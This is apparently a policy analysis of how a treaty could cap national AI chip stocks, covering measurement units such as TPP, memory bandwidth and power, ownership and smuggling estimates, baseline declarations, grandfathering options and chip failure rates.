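The rule sets a licensing threshold for data centres but no national maximum for any of the five countries. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), computing power becomes "significant" above 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s. A data centre above that threshold needs a licence, and BIS decides each case separately, so a large data centre could still win approval. BIS adds together data centres that share work over a network, but ten unconnected ones could each supply 750 H100s without crossing the threshold.

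### Choosing a number and keeping it current

All three rules measure chips in TPP, which suggests that a treaty could use a unit that exporters already report. TPP accounts for faster chips but not for other features that matter, such as memory, which is presumably why the H200 rule has a separate memory limit.

Exemptions for small users depend heavily on what a limit is for. Scher and colleagues would start monitoring at sixteen H100s because they want to prevent secret training runs. BIS mainly wanted to keep other countries about a year behind the frontier, so it could exempt up to 1,700 H100s a year. Its exemption would also suit a stock limit badly because it renewed every January. A buyer who used all of it for three years would own 5,100 H100s and still count as small. A stock limit would have to base exemptions on the total number of chips held rather than on annual purchases.

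Keeping the cap up to date is harder. BIS fixed the national allocation for three years and said the allocation would let countries develop any model short of the frontier. At half of peak speed, 50,000 H100s in one cluster could do 10^26 FLOP in 47 days. BIS expected models trained with that much compute to be the next, more dangerous generation, and according to Kaplan, most of the Claude models released in 2026 took no more than that to train. A country would also need Anthropic's methods to match those models, but within two years the allocation was too generous for its purpose. Counting in TPP could not have prevented this, because the improvement came from algorithms.

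For certified companies, BIS instead published a schedule of rising limits. This lets companies plan, but it depends on an accurate forecast, and BIS did not try to forecast beyond 2027. The H200 ceiling needs no forecast because it follows American purchases. But CNAS noticed that American buyers had already moved on to newer chips, so the ceiling had almost stopped rising. A treaty could avoid that problem by setting one country's limit as a share of another's whole stock. This would help keep rivals in balance without slowing either down.

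The next administration could discard whichever method BIS chose. Within a year, the US government went from publishing a quota of 50,000 H100s for friendly countries to permitting perhaps 850,000 H200s for its main rival. A treaty would be harder to abandon, but also slower to correct when its cap turned out to be wrong.

BIS enforces export quotas through the seller, so it can cap purchases without the buyer's consent. A mutual limit would instead require the United States to count its own companies' chips and let foreigners check the count, and China would have to do the same for chips made by Huawei, which no American quota covers. The European reaction does not settle whether governments resent any ceiling or only one set by Washington. Austria might well find a limit fairer if it also bound the United States, but American companies probably would not. They would have the most to lose,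 and their chip suppliers fought a rule that left these companies free to buy as many chips as they liked at home.

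## Measuring holdings by chip count or by total performance

A treaty could count chips or limit the electricity they draw, instead of using TPP as the American quotas did. These units give very different results because AI chips vary so much. The table lists peak speeds for 16-bit numbers.

| Chip | Peak speed (trillion FLOP per second) | TPP | H100-equivalents | Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | Power (watts) |
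|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 0.32 | 2.0 | 400 |
| Nvidia H100 | 989 | 15,824 | 1 | 3.35 | 700 |
| Nvidia H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 0.15 | 4.0 | 400 |
| Nvidia B200 | 2,250 | 36,000 | 2.3 | 8.0 | 1,000 |
| Nvidia GB300 (one GPU) | 2,500 | 40,000 | 2.5 | 8.0 | 1,400 |
| Google TPU7x | 2,307 | 36,912 | 2.3 | 7.4 | Not published |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | About 750 | About 12,000 | 0.76 | 3.2 | Not published |

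The Huawei chip's speed and TPP are inferred from CNAS production estimates, which imply that a 910C has about three quarters of an H200's TPP. The GB300 already has a successor, Vera Rubin, for which Nvidia published test results in November 2026.

### Counting chips

A limit on the number of chips is the easiest to check, since an inspector can read serial numbers without knowing anything about a chip's speed. But a cap of one million chips allows about 5 billion TPP if the holder uses A100s and 36 billion if it uses B200s. A company at its limit could replace its A100s with B200s and have seven times the computing power while still complying. The companies with the most money would do this first. A country that cannot buy the best American chips could not make this swap, and a million 910Cs would give it only a third of the computing power of a rival's million B200s.

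A limit on the number of chips would also give manufacturers a reason to put more computing power into each one. The B200 already combines two pieces of silicon in one package, and the American company Cerebras sells a processor that takes up an entire silicon wafer. That processor and an A100 would each count as one chip under the limit.

### Adding up performance

Measuring holdings by total processing performance (TPP) removes the incentive to swap weak chips for strong ones, but it ignores memory. Nvidia designed the H20 for China to comply with American export limits. It has 15% of an H100's TPP but 19% more memory bandwidth, which matters a great deal for running a trained model.

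A language model produces one token (a word or part of one) at a time, and for each token the chip must read the model's weights from memory. If a model has 70 billion weights of one byte each, an H100 can read them all 48 times a second and an H20 57 times, so the H20 is faster for a single user. With many users at once, the chip reads the weights once and applies them to every user's conversation, so it does more calculation per read. On these figures, the H100 overtakes the H20 at about 44 users, and with several hundred it could produce nearly seven times as many tokens. This estimate leaves out the memory traffic for the conversations themselves; including it would help the H20.

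A cap of one million H100-equivalents would allow 6.7 million H20s, which together would have eight times the memory bandwidth of a million H100s. The H20s would be no better for training, but they would be several times as useful for some kinds of inference.

*Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) presents an Epoch AI index of how well chips perform inference, or running a finished model, that accounts for memory and communication between chips. According to *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (Nexithon Technologies, 2026), the index rates a GB300 at about 25 times an H100's capacity for agentic work, in which a model carries out long tasks with software tools, although the GB300 is only 2.5 times as fast on 8-bit numbers. If a limit of one million H100-equivalents were counted by 8-bit speed, a holder could own 400,000 GB300s and do about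 as much agentic work as ten million H100s.

That is a modelled result for one type of work, and the advantage of better memory can be much smaller. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100 and 43% more bandwidth, but Amazon's cloud guidance, which Nexithon Technologies also cites, puts its throughput only about 9% higher. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) points out that the computing speed agents need relative to memory bandwidth varies substantially by use. A single conversion rate therefore can't be right for every job.

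A chip's peak speed also depends on how it is measured. Nvidia's recent chips can skip some multiplications by zero, a feature called sparsity, which doubles their advertised speed on suitable models. youngju.dev (2026) lists the H100 at 1,979 trillion FLOP per second for 16-bit numbers, which is the figure with sparsity. Codesota's *Silicon, priced honestly* (2026) lists the H100 at 989 but the B200 at 4,500, apparently mixing the two conventions, which makes the B200 look 4.5 times as fast as the H100 instead of 2.3 times. A treaty would have to specify one convention, because otherwise two honest declarations of the same stock could differ by a factor of two.

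Another problem is that TPP does not capture the gains from using shorter numbers. Most chips run twice as fast when the bit length halves, which leaves TPP unchanged. SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* lists the B200 at 9,000 trillion operations per second for 4-bit numbers, four times its 16-bit speed, but its TPP is 36,000 at both lengths. If developers learn to do with 4 bits what used to take 16, they get four times as many useful operations from the same stock without changing the declared total. An earlier switch, from ordinary 32-bit arithmetic to specialised 16-bit circuits, made chips about ten times as fast, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023).

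The GB300 is an exception because its 4-bit speed, about 15,000 trillion operations per second, is six times its 16-bit speed. Its TPP is 60,000 at 4 bits and 40,000 at 16 bits. A million GB300s would count as 3.8 million H100-equivalents under a rule that used the 4-bit figure and 2.5 million under one that used the 16-bit figure.

Chips rarely reach their peak speed. spillfill's *AI Accelerator Comparison Tables* (2024) reports that in August 2023 an H100 reached 670 trillion FLOP per second in a 16-bit test, 68% of its rated speed. Such shortfalls distort a comparison of stockpiles only if they differ between makes of chip. If Huawei's chips reached a third of their peak in a job where Nvidia's reached half, a TPP total would overstate China's effective stock by 50% relative to an American one.

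Links between chips matter too. The GB300 comes in groups of 72 connected GPUs, and Li's index, as Nexithon Technologies reports it, gives each GPU about 1.9 times the capacity of a closely related chip that comes in groups of eight. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* discusses an interview in which Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, suggested that China could make up for weaker chips by using four or ten times as many, since AI is a parallel computing problem. This is the best argument for adding up TPP. It holds well when chips work on separate conversations, but less well in large training runs.

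### Who sets the conversion rates

Calculating the total performance of a stockpile that mixes chip types requires conversion rates between them. Larsen and Dean propose that companies log the type of chip used for every job (their example includes GB200s, TPUs, Amazon's Trainium2 and H100s), convert the hours into one unit such as H100-equivalents, and publish the ratios they used. In a version of the proposal on the AI Futures Project's blog, they use the term "quality-adjusted GPU-hours", which would allow a chip to count for more or less than its peak speed implies.

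Publishing the conversion ratios lets outsiders recalculate the total. But under a stock limit, every company would gain by choosing ratios that understated its own chips' performance, so the parties would probably need one official table of ratios. In the same set of estimates, CNAS used TPP to convert Huawei's chips and 8-bit speed to convert AMD's. The two methods agree for most chips, but they would give different results for the GB300 if TPP included 4-bit arithmetic.

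An alternative is to run the same test on every chip and weight each chip by its result. SemiAnalysis' *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead* (2026) compares Google's TPU7x with Nvidia's B200 and B300 at the same 8-bit precision, so differences in precision don't distort the comparison. But it attributes part of the TPU's performance to improved software, so a chip's weight would depend on the date of the test. A company could also make its chips count for less by tuning the software badly.

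Benchmark results depend heavily on the test settings. Nexithon Technologies quotes figures in which a Vera Rubin system produced about 48,900 tokens per second when handling 1,536 requests at once and about 800 when handling five. Both results are correct, but they differ by a factor of about 61. The performance listed on a specification sheet is a cruder measure of a chip's value, but the chip's owner cannot change it by running the chip differently.

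### Electrical power

Electricity is the only one of these units that outsiders can estimate without entering the building, because power lines, substations and cooling equipment are hard to hide at a large site. Koopmanschap and Barten say that satellites reliably detect data centres above 10 megawatts, which they equate with about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. Some companies already describe their computing power in gigawatts. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* puts OpenAI's computing power at 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025.

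How much performance a given amount of power supports depends on the chips. On the specifications above, one gigawatt would run 2.5 million A100s, equal to about 790,000 H100s, or one million B200s, equal to 2.3 million H100s. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* puts the world total at over 10 gigawatts in January 2026, or very roughly 670 watts per H100-equivalent. A country with old chips would reach a power limit with much less computing performance than a country with new ones.

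A power limit also weakens quickly as chips become more efficient. Nvidia advertises up to 15 times as much output per megawatt from a GB300 system as from H200s on one large model, and up to 80 times on another. For Vera Rubin, it advertises up to 30 times as much again at one particular speed per user. Wccftech's trade article *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports a different test, in which the GB300 ran 61,400 simultaneous agents per megawatt, about 24 times the H200's 2,600. These are a seller's figures under favourable settings, but Li's index also implies a large gain. It rates the GB300 at 25 times the H100, and the GB300 draws twice the power, so it would do about 12 times as much agentic work per watt.

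A power limit must also specify where power is measured. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI's figure most likely refers to the peak draw of the computing equipment, excluding cooling. According to US data for 2023 that Epoch AI uses elsewhere, specialised AI data centres drew 1.14 watts in total for each watt of computing, compared with 1.43 for data centres in general. If a treaty measured power at the site's grid connection, an owner could therefore run 25% more chips by moving from an average data centre to a specialised one.

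The worst problem with limiting a stockpile by its power draw is that chips in a warehouse draw no power. An owner could also stay under the limit by running twice as many chips at low speed, then speed them all up after deciding to break the agreement. Power is probably more useful as a check on declarations than as the limit itself. If a company declares 10,000 H100s at a site that draws 50 megawatts, far more than those chips need, inspectors have good reason to visit.

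### Combining the units

A treaty could set separate ceilings for total TPP and total memory bandwidth. Or it could give each chip a single weight, equal to its TPP or its bandwidth relative to an H100, whichever is larger. An H20 would then count as 1.19 H100s instead of 0.15, and a limit of one million H100-equivalents would allow about 840,000 H20s rather than 6.7 million. The weight of a B200 would rise only from 2.3 to 2.4. This seems a large improvement for a rule that needs only one more figure from each chip's specification sheet.

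Including memory bandwidth in declarations would make them somewhat harder to check against sales. When Epoch AI added up the memory bandwidth of all AI chips shipped, its main difficulty was that Nvidia's accounts combine sales of the H100 and H200, which have different bandwidths. The two chips have the same total processing performance (TPP), so a TPP total can be calculated without separating them. This problem would affect foreign analysts working from company accounts, but not inspectors who can read model numbers.

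Even the combined weight leaves out the links between chips. Negotiators could add a third factor for those links and a fourth for 4-bit arithmetic, but each added factor is one more thing that owners can dispute and manufacturers can design around. Some new chips will not fit any formula. Etched, an American start-up, designed a chip with the operations of the transformer architecture built into the silicon, so its operations do not correspond one for one to a GPU's. A technical body would have to assign a weight to such chips before their first sale, much as arms treaties assign a number of warheads to each type of missile.

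Fixing a chip's performance weight permanently would let buyers plan. Raising it when better software appears would keep the total accurate, but could put owners over the limit even if they bought no new chips.

### Gaming cards and small holdings

Most estimates and proposals leave out consumer graphics cards. Epoch AI excludes gaming GPUs from its count of Nvidia's AI chips, though it notes that some people in AI use them. Koopmanschap and Barten also exclude them and leave open whether they could be used to break an agreement.

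The best gaming cards are powerful. Nvidia's RTX 5090 scores about 6,700 TPP, more than an A100, so 38 of them would match the computing speed of sixteen H100s. They are worse for large models because each has only 32 gigabytes of memory and no fast direct link to its neighbours, whereas the H100's links can carry 900 gigabytes per second, according to youngju.dev. RTX 5090s can still run small models well, and 100,000 of them would have the TPP of about 42,000 H100s.

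A treaty could exempt gaming cards by name, but manufacturers would then have a reason to sell AI chips as gaming cards. It could instead exempt every chip below a set TPP. A threshold of 2,400 would count the RTX 5090 but exempt the H20, which is far more useful for serving large models. Raising the threshold to 7,000 would exempt the RTX 5090, but also the A100. Adding a memory threshold would help catch the H20, which has 96 gigabytes, though designers could keep chips just below that threshold too.

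Exempting small owners and counting every chip that a large owner holds would avoid most of these difficulties. A million gamers with one RTX 5090 each own the equivalent of 420,000 H100s, but nobody can use all that computing power for one project without first renting or buying the cards. A company that collected them would cross the threshold and have to declare them with its other chips. The threshold could not be very low. If it were 16 H100-equivalents, an internet café or animation studio with 40 of these cards would have to file a declaration. A threshold of 1,000, or about 2,400 cards, would spare nearly all such businesses but allow larger holdings to go undeclared.

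### How a fixed limit loosens over time

Better algorithms let a capped stock of chips do more, whichever of these units the cap uses. Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) that algorithmic efficiency rises about sixfold a year. At that rate, a constant stock can do six times as much after one year and 36 times as much after two. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend of threefold a year, which would give a factor of nine after two years.

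A fixed cap would still slow the growth in what developers can do. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. If hardware kept growing at that rate and algorithms improved sixfold a year, developers could do about 240 times as much after two years. If hardware were frozen, they could do 36 times as much, or less if algorithmic research itself depends on having more chips.

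To hold capability constant, the cap would have to fall as fast as efficiency rises:

C(t) = C(0) / g^t

Here C(0) is the starting limit, t is the number of years and g is the yearly gain in efficiency. If the unit also doesn't account for hardware improvements, the divisor has to include them. Epoch AI found in 2023 that chip speed at a given precision had doubled every 2.3 years, or grown 1.35-fold a year. A limit on the number of chips would then have to fall by a factor of 6 × 1.35, about eight, each year. For agentic work, a limit measured in 8-bit speed needs a larger correction, because Li's figures imply that capacity grew 1.8 times as fast as computing speed.

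Choosing g is difficult. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score fell 13-fold a year over five years. That overstates the gain for a fixed stock, since part of the fall comes from cheaper hardware. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, adjusted the posted prices of AI services for quality and found that they roughly halved each year. The cost per completed task stopped falling altogether because reasoning models used more tokens. Zhu's estimate of the yearly price trend is fragile, since leaving out benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data moved it by more than half its size, though the ranking of models hardly changed.

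Prices are only a rough guide to efficiency, but they show how much the schedules could differ. Each row starts from one million H100-equivalents.

| Basis for the yearly rate | Yearly factor | Limit after one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu, quality-adjusted prices | 2.1 | 480,000 | 230,000 | 110,000 |
| Scher and colleagues, historical trend | 3 | 330,000 | 110,000 | 37,000 |
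| Ho and colleagues, algorithmic efficiency | 6 | 170,000 | 28,000 | 4,600 |
| Roodman and Bye, cost of a benchmark score | 13 | 77,000 | 5,900 | 460 |

An automatic schedule has the strong advantage that it doesn't have to be renegotiated every year. Its defenders can also argue that the public need not lose existing services, because if a model of given ability needs a sixth of the computation, a sixth of the chips can serve the same customers. Zhu's result on completed tasks casts some doubt on this argument, since newer models may use up the saving by running longer on each request.

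The case against lowering the limit over time is stronger if the schedule is steep. Owners would have to give up five sixths of their chips in the first year, based on an estimate that could be wrong by a factor of two or more. If scarce hardware slowed algorithmic research, the formula would keep lowering the limit to offset progress that had not happened. Hidden chips would also matter more with each cut. An undeclared stock of 10,000 H100s would go from 1% of the legal limit to 36% in two years. If the limit is only meant to keep rivals in balance, it does not need to fall as long as both have access to the same algorithms.

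Regular reviews would let the parties use new evidence, but it still matters what happens to the cap when they disagree. A cap that stays in place until everyone agrees to lower it lets one party block every reduction, while a cap that falls until everyone agrees to stop lets one party make the others keep scrapping chips for no technical reason. A gradual automatic cut with an option to go faster might be easier to agree on, but it would not keep up with technical progress. With cuts of a quarter and sixfold progress each year, the remaining chips could do 20 times as much after two years as the original stock did at the start.

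## Who owns AI chips now, and how existing stocks would be declared

A stock limit would begin with a baseline declaration, in which each holder states what it owns. Nobody has collected such declarations for AI chips. The best substitute is Epoch AI's dataset, which estimates who owned the chips sold between 2022 and the end of 2025.

| Owner | H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 | Share of world total |
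|---|---|---|
| Google | About 5 million | 25% |
| Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Oracle together | About 9.3 million | 46% |
| CoreWeave | 852,000 | 4% |
| xAI | 550,000 | 3% |
| Chinese companies, legal purchases only | 1.12 million | 6% |
| Everyone else | 3.36 million | 17% |

CoreWeave rents out AI chips, and xAI is the AI developer that merged with SpaceX. The second row is calculated by subtraction. Epoch AI estimates that the five largest American owners held 71% of the world's AI computing power, up from 63% in early 2024, and Google's share accounts for 5 million of that.

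Koopmanschap and Barten give the world total as 20.2 million chips, of which Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to named owners. The unit is almost certainly H100-equivalents rather than chips. The five largest owners hold 71% of the 20.2 million, or 14.3 million, and adding CoreWeave and xAI gives the same 15.7 million. The distinction matters for China, which has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number but only about 10% of their computing power (何, 2026, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*).

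Knowing who owns the chips does not reveal where they are. Koopmanschap and Barten write that Epoch AI has identified the buildings that house just 15% of the total, though it looked only for large sites.

These figures are also a year old, and the stock is growing fast. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped enough of them in the third quarter of 2026 to equal 2 million H100s. If the world total grew 2.6-fold during 2026, as it did in the latest year that Li measured, it would now be about 52 million. Growth at that rate adds 8% a month, so a treaty would have to fix one date for all declarations. Otherwise, a country that counted its chips a month after another would appear to have 8% more just because of the delay.

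### How Epoch AI builds its estimates

Nvidia does not publish a list of who owns its chips, so Epoch AI estimates chip numbers from revenue. It splits Nvidia's quarterly revenue from AI computing ($102.3 billion in the year to January 2025) among chip models, using remarks in earnings calls, and divides each share by an average price.

Epoch AI next assigns the chips to buyers. According to its *Methodology*, Nvidia has said that its five largest cloud and internet customers bring in slightly over half of its data-centre revenue, and financial analysts have estimated how that revenue is divided among them. For 2025, Epoch AI settled on 21% for Microsoft, about 13% for Meta, about 9% each for Amazon and Google, and 7% to 8% for Oracle. It checked some of these shares against the companies' capital spending. It raised Meta's share from the analysts' estimate of 11% because that figure would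 have meant that Nvidia's share of Meta's capital spending fell in 2025, just as AI was driving that spending up.

Large customers also get discounts, so they receive more chips for each dollar. If they make up a share h of the market and pay a fraction d less than everyone else, their chip count has to be multiplied by

(1 − h × d) / (1 − d)

With half the market and a 10% discount, this comes to 0.95 / 0.90, or about 1.06.

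Epoch AI estimated CoreWeave's chip stock from its power capacity. During 2024 the company added 197,000 GPUs and 290 megawatts, or 1,472 watts per GPU including the rest of the server and network. In 2025 it published only its megawatts, which Epoch AI converted into chips, allowing for newer models that draw more power. As a check, Epoch AI calculated that such a fleet should earn $4.93 billion at typical rental prices, close to CoreWeave's actual revenue of $5.1 billion. Errors could have cancelled out, though, because the calculation depends on assumed prices and an assumed 80% rental rate.

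The uncertainty is larger for other companies. Epoch AI estimates that Google's TPUs amount to almost 4 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 3.1 to 4.5 million. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives ranges for individual chips and quarters, and the top figure is typically about twice the bottom one. The data omit some hardware, such as the hundreds of thousands of chips that Meta designed for itself, and don't subtract chips that owners have retired.

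Simple bookkeeping errors can also be large. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) records that on 15 April the organisation found it had counted Oracle's Nvidia chips twice, because it had not subtracted them from the "Other" category. The correction removed about a million H100-equivalents, around 5% of the world total. A treaty body could make the same mistake whenever one company owns chips and another operates them, because both might declare them. Epoch AI's *FAQ* says the organisation assigns ownership without strict legal criteria and credits rented chips to the cloud company. That is good enough for research, but a treaty would need a legal definition of ownership.

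### Smuggled chips

The 1.12 million H100-equivalents in the table for China are mostly Huawei chips and include about 400,000 from Nvidia's legal sales. The total excludes chips that reached China in violation of US export controls. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates these at 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

That figure blends two estimates. The first starts from the roughly 282,000 H100-equivalents that indictments and press investigations allege were diverted from the legal supply chain. Nearly 90% of these are in two cases, which involve employees of the server maker Supermicro and the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed. Epoch AI lowers the total because some allegations may be false or exaggerated, then raises it to about 530,000 by assuming that authorities and journalists have noticed roughly a quarter of all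 diversion. The second estimate multiplies the number of Chinese dealers by the number of chips each sells, which gives about 700,000. Each estimate depends on a number that is little better than an educated guess. The share of diversion noticed could be 10% or 80%, and an average dealer might sell 200 chips a year or 12,000.

Other estimates are lower but overlap with this one. A ChinaTalk analyst estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents, or 378,000 actual chips, for the same period. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate of over 450,000 smuggled chips, which looks like ChinaTalk's H100-equivalent figure relabeled as a number of chips.

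Trade statistics offer a partial check on estimates of smuggling. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* compares Chinese and Malaysian records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At about $31,000 a chip, the price implied by the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion gap would pay for roughly 100,000 chips. Customs records can disagree for innocent reasons, so the gap supports the view that smuggling is large but does not measure it.

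With the central estimate of smuggling included, China's stock is about 1.78 million H100-equivalents, or nearly 9% of the world total. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* separately estimates a similar share from customs and production data, with about 10% of the computing power sold since 2022 in China and 72% in the United States. The smuggled chips are probably part of the 3.36 million in the table's last row, since Epoch AI assumes they passed through server makers and small cloud companies rather than the tech giants.

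### The balance behind a declaration

Inspectors could test a country's declaration by comparing it with what the country ought to have:

discrepancy = made + imported − exported − scrapped − declared

China is the hardest large case. The example below uses two invented figures, supposing that China scrapped 90,000 H100-equivalents, about 5% of its stock, and declared 1.1 million. The other figures are Epoch AI's estimates, and the zero for exports reflects the lack of evidence that Huawei sells many AI chips abroad.

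| Item | Low smuggling | Central | High smuggling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made at home or legally imported | 1,120,000 | 1,120,000 | 1,120,000 |
| Smuggled in | 290,000 | 660,000 | 1,600,000 |
| Exported | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Scrapped | −90,000 | −90,000 | −90,000 |
| Declared | −1,100,000 | −1,100,000 | −1,100,000 |
| Discrepancy | 220,000 | 590,000 | 1,530,000 |

An inspector with only these data would know that chips were missing, but not whether there were enough to build two clusters of 100,000 H100s or fifteen.

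For the whole world, exports and imports cancel out, but the total is so large that even a small percentage error can exceed the size of a dangerous cluster. A 5% error in 20.2 million H100-equivalents is about a million, or ten clusters of 100,000. To notice one missing cluster of that size, inspectors would need to get the total right to within 0.5%, or to within 0.2% if the stock is now 52 million. Adding up many holders' figures helps only if their errors are unrelated. If ten equal holders were each wrong by about 5% in random directions, the combined error would be about 1.6% (5% divided by the square root of ten), which is still about three clusters. A wrong assumption about Nvidia's average price would push all ten figures in the same direction, so the errors would not cancel.

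A count of chips in working data centres would also miss those sold but not yet running. Epoch AI estimates that about 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold by the end of 2025 but, assuming a three-month delay between sale and use, only about 16 million were running. Nvidia also held $21 billion of inventory, which the ownership figures exclude. A declaration would therefore have to include chips in warehouses, in server factories and in transit.

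Inspectors would have much better information than Epoch AI, however. Outsiders have to estimate chip numbers from revenue, whereas Nvidia and TSMC know how many chips they made, and an inspector can match serial numbers. For example, according to press reports, Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, but Nvidia catalogued equipment equivalent to about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The difference of 50,000 would not be visible in a world total, but it gives an investigator a place to start. It does not prove smuggling, since chips can be in storage or in transit.

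Serial numbers are less useful once a chip has passed through several intermediaries. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government needs rules requiring sellers to identify their customers, or similar measures, to learn how buyers evade its controls. The declaration's line for scrapped chips is also open to abuse unless inspectors certify each chip's destruction. For chips made in China, the country under inspection would hold the production records.

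### Four ways to treat existing chips

After the declarations are submitted, the parties have to decide how much of the existing stock each holder may keep. The table starts with the 15.7 million H100-equivalents held by the named American companies and the estimated 1.78 million held by China, including smuggled chips.

| Rule | American companies | China | A newcomer with no chips |
|---|---|---|---|
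| Full grandfathering | 15.7 million | 1.78 million | None |
| Common ceiling of 2 million per country | 2 million | Up to 2 million | Up to 2 million |
| 50% cut from the baseline | 7.9 million | 0.89 million | None |
| Keep but not replace | 15.7 million, then falling | 1.78 million, then falling | None |

Full grandfathering would be the easiest option for current chip owners to accept, since they would keep all their chips. It would also lock in the American companies' lead of nearly nine to one. Newcomers could get chips only by buying or renting them from existing owners.

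A common ceiling would have the opposite effect. With a limit of 2 million chips per country, the American companies would lose 87% of their chips and China could add 12%. A country with no chips could build up to the same level as the United States, which would suit India or Brazil but would also raise the number of countries able to train large models. With a limit of one million chips per company instead, Google would lose four fifths of its stock, while CoreWeave and xAI would lose nothing.

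Cutting both countries' stocks by the same percentage sounds fair and would leave the ratio between them unchanged. The absolute gap would halve, from 13.9 million to 7 million H100-equivalents, but China might still see this as the worse deal. A holder with 7.9 million could carry out several very large training runs at once and still serve its customers, whereas one with 0.89 million would have to choose among these uses.

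Letting owners keep chips but not replace them would delay their losses until the chips fail. The rule would favour whoever has the newest hardware on the day it starts. American companies have been buying most of that hardware, and 何 reports that the United States acquired 78% of new AI computing power in the first half of 2026. How long their advantage would last depends on how fast chips fail. The rule would be hardest on newcomers, who could never buy a new chip, and on Huawei, which would lose its home market.

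The choice also affects whether holders declare their stocks honestly. Under a common ceiling, anyone above it gains by declaring too little. Under grandfathering or a percentage cut, a larger baseline means a larger allowance, so holders gain by declaring too much. A company with 900,000 working chips and 100,000 dead ones could declare a million and meet a 10% cut by scrapping only the dead ones. Exaggeration is much easier to catch than concealment, because an inspector can ask to see the declared chips. This seems a good reason to base allowances on chips that inspectors have seen working, even though it rewards the companies that bought the most. Owners who left chips out would then get a smaller allowance.

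### South Africa, fissile material and machine guns

South Africa's nuclear declaration is the best-known test of whether inspectors can check that a first inventory is complete. The country joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991 and gave the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) a list of its nuclear material that autumn. It had been producing highly enriched uranium at a pilot plant for years without full inspections, so the agency had to work out how much material there should have been as well as measure what was there.

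Inspectors went through the plant's old operating records and compared what went in with what came out. Enrichment neither creates nor destroys uranium-235, so the amount in the raw material has to equal the total in the product and the waste. The first calculations showed apparent discrepancies. After further work on the records, the agency concluded that the declared amounts were consistent with what the plant could have produced, given the uncertainties. In March 1993 President F. W. de Klerk revealed that South Africa had built six nuclear bombs and taken them apart before joining the treaty. The agency then extended its checks to the former weapons programme and found no sign that the declaration was incomplete.

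Checking South Africa's uranium balance took about two years, in a country that had shut down the plant, opened its records and wanted to be believed, so the case is little guide to checking a country that falsifies its records. A chip balance would be easier to check in that chips are separate objects and most of the production records are in Taiwan, outside the control of either main rival. But there are millions of chips and they change hands, whereas South Africa's uranium came from a few sites under one government.

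A dispute over existing stocks can stop an agreement, as it has with the proposed fissile material cut-off treaty, which would ban the production of plutonium and highly enriched uranium for weapons. In 1995 the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva agreed on a negotiating mandate that left open whether the treaty would cover material already produced. India, the United States and other nuclear powers wanted to ban only future production. Pakistan objected that this would lock in India's larger stock, and since 2009 it has used the conference's consensus rule to block negotiations, so there is still no treaty.

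If Washington proposed full grandfathering, China would be in a position like Pakistan's, but with less reason to wait. Pakistan kept producing fissile material during the stalemate and could hope to narrow the gap. The gap in AI chips has been widening, so a baseline two years from now might well be worse for China than one today. That could change if Huawei's output grew much faster than Nvidia's.

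The American machine-gun registry is an example of grandfathering that did take effect. The Firearm Owners' Protection Act banned private ownership of machine guns except those that people lawfully owned before 19 May 1986. Owners may sell these guns with federal approval, but no new ones can enter the private market. Prices have since climbed from hundreds or a few thousand dollars to tens of thousands. Grandfathered chips could bring their owners a similar windfall if demand for AI kept growing, although chips don't last for decades as machine guns do. Newcomers would pay for that windfall through higher prices for renting chips.

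A rule that let owners keep chips but not replace them would need to define clearly which repairs count as replacement. Machine gun owners can replace worn parts but not the receiver, the frame that legally counts as the gun. A chip rule could similarly allow new power supplies and cables but treat a new processor module as a new chip.

Federal law had required owners to register machine guns since 1934, so the 1986 Act closed a list that already existed. Chip negotiators would have no such list. In 1968 the government also held a one-month amnesty in which people could register illegal guns without being prosecuted for having them. A similar amnesty might bring smuggled chips into a baseline. Epoch AI notes that selling export-controlled chips is not illegal inside China. Owners there therefore have less to fear from their own government than from the US government, which could use the chips'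 serial numbers to trace and prosecute the suppliers. An amnesty would have to protect those suppliers too, or at least keep the serial numbers away from American prosecutors. The US government might refuse, since it would be forgiving people who broke its export controls and letting China keep the chips they sold.

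## How fast AI chips wear out, and whether ageing could shrink a stock

If a treaty let owners keep their chips but not replace them, stocks would shrink only as fast as chips failed or owners retired them. The most frequently quoted failure rate, 9% a year from Meta's training of its Llama 3 model, counts interruptions to a computing job. The few records of chips that operators had to replace suggest a lower rate.

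### Interruptions and dead chips

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's paper on the model, lists what stopped the job during 54 days of training on 16,384 H100s. Of 419 unexpected interruptions, Meta attributed 148 to faulty GPUs and 72 to their high-bandwidth memory. Scaled up to a year, that is

(148 + 72) / 16,384 × 365 / 54 = 9.1%

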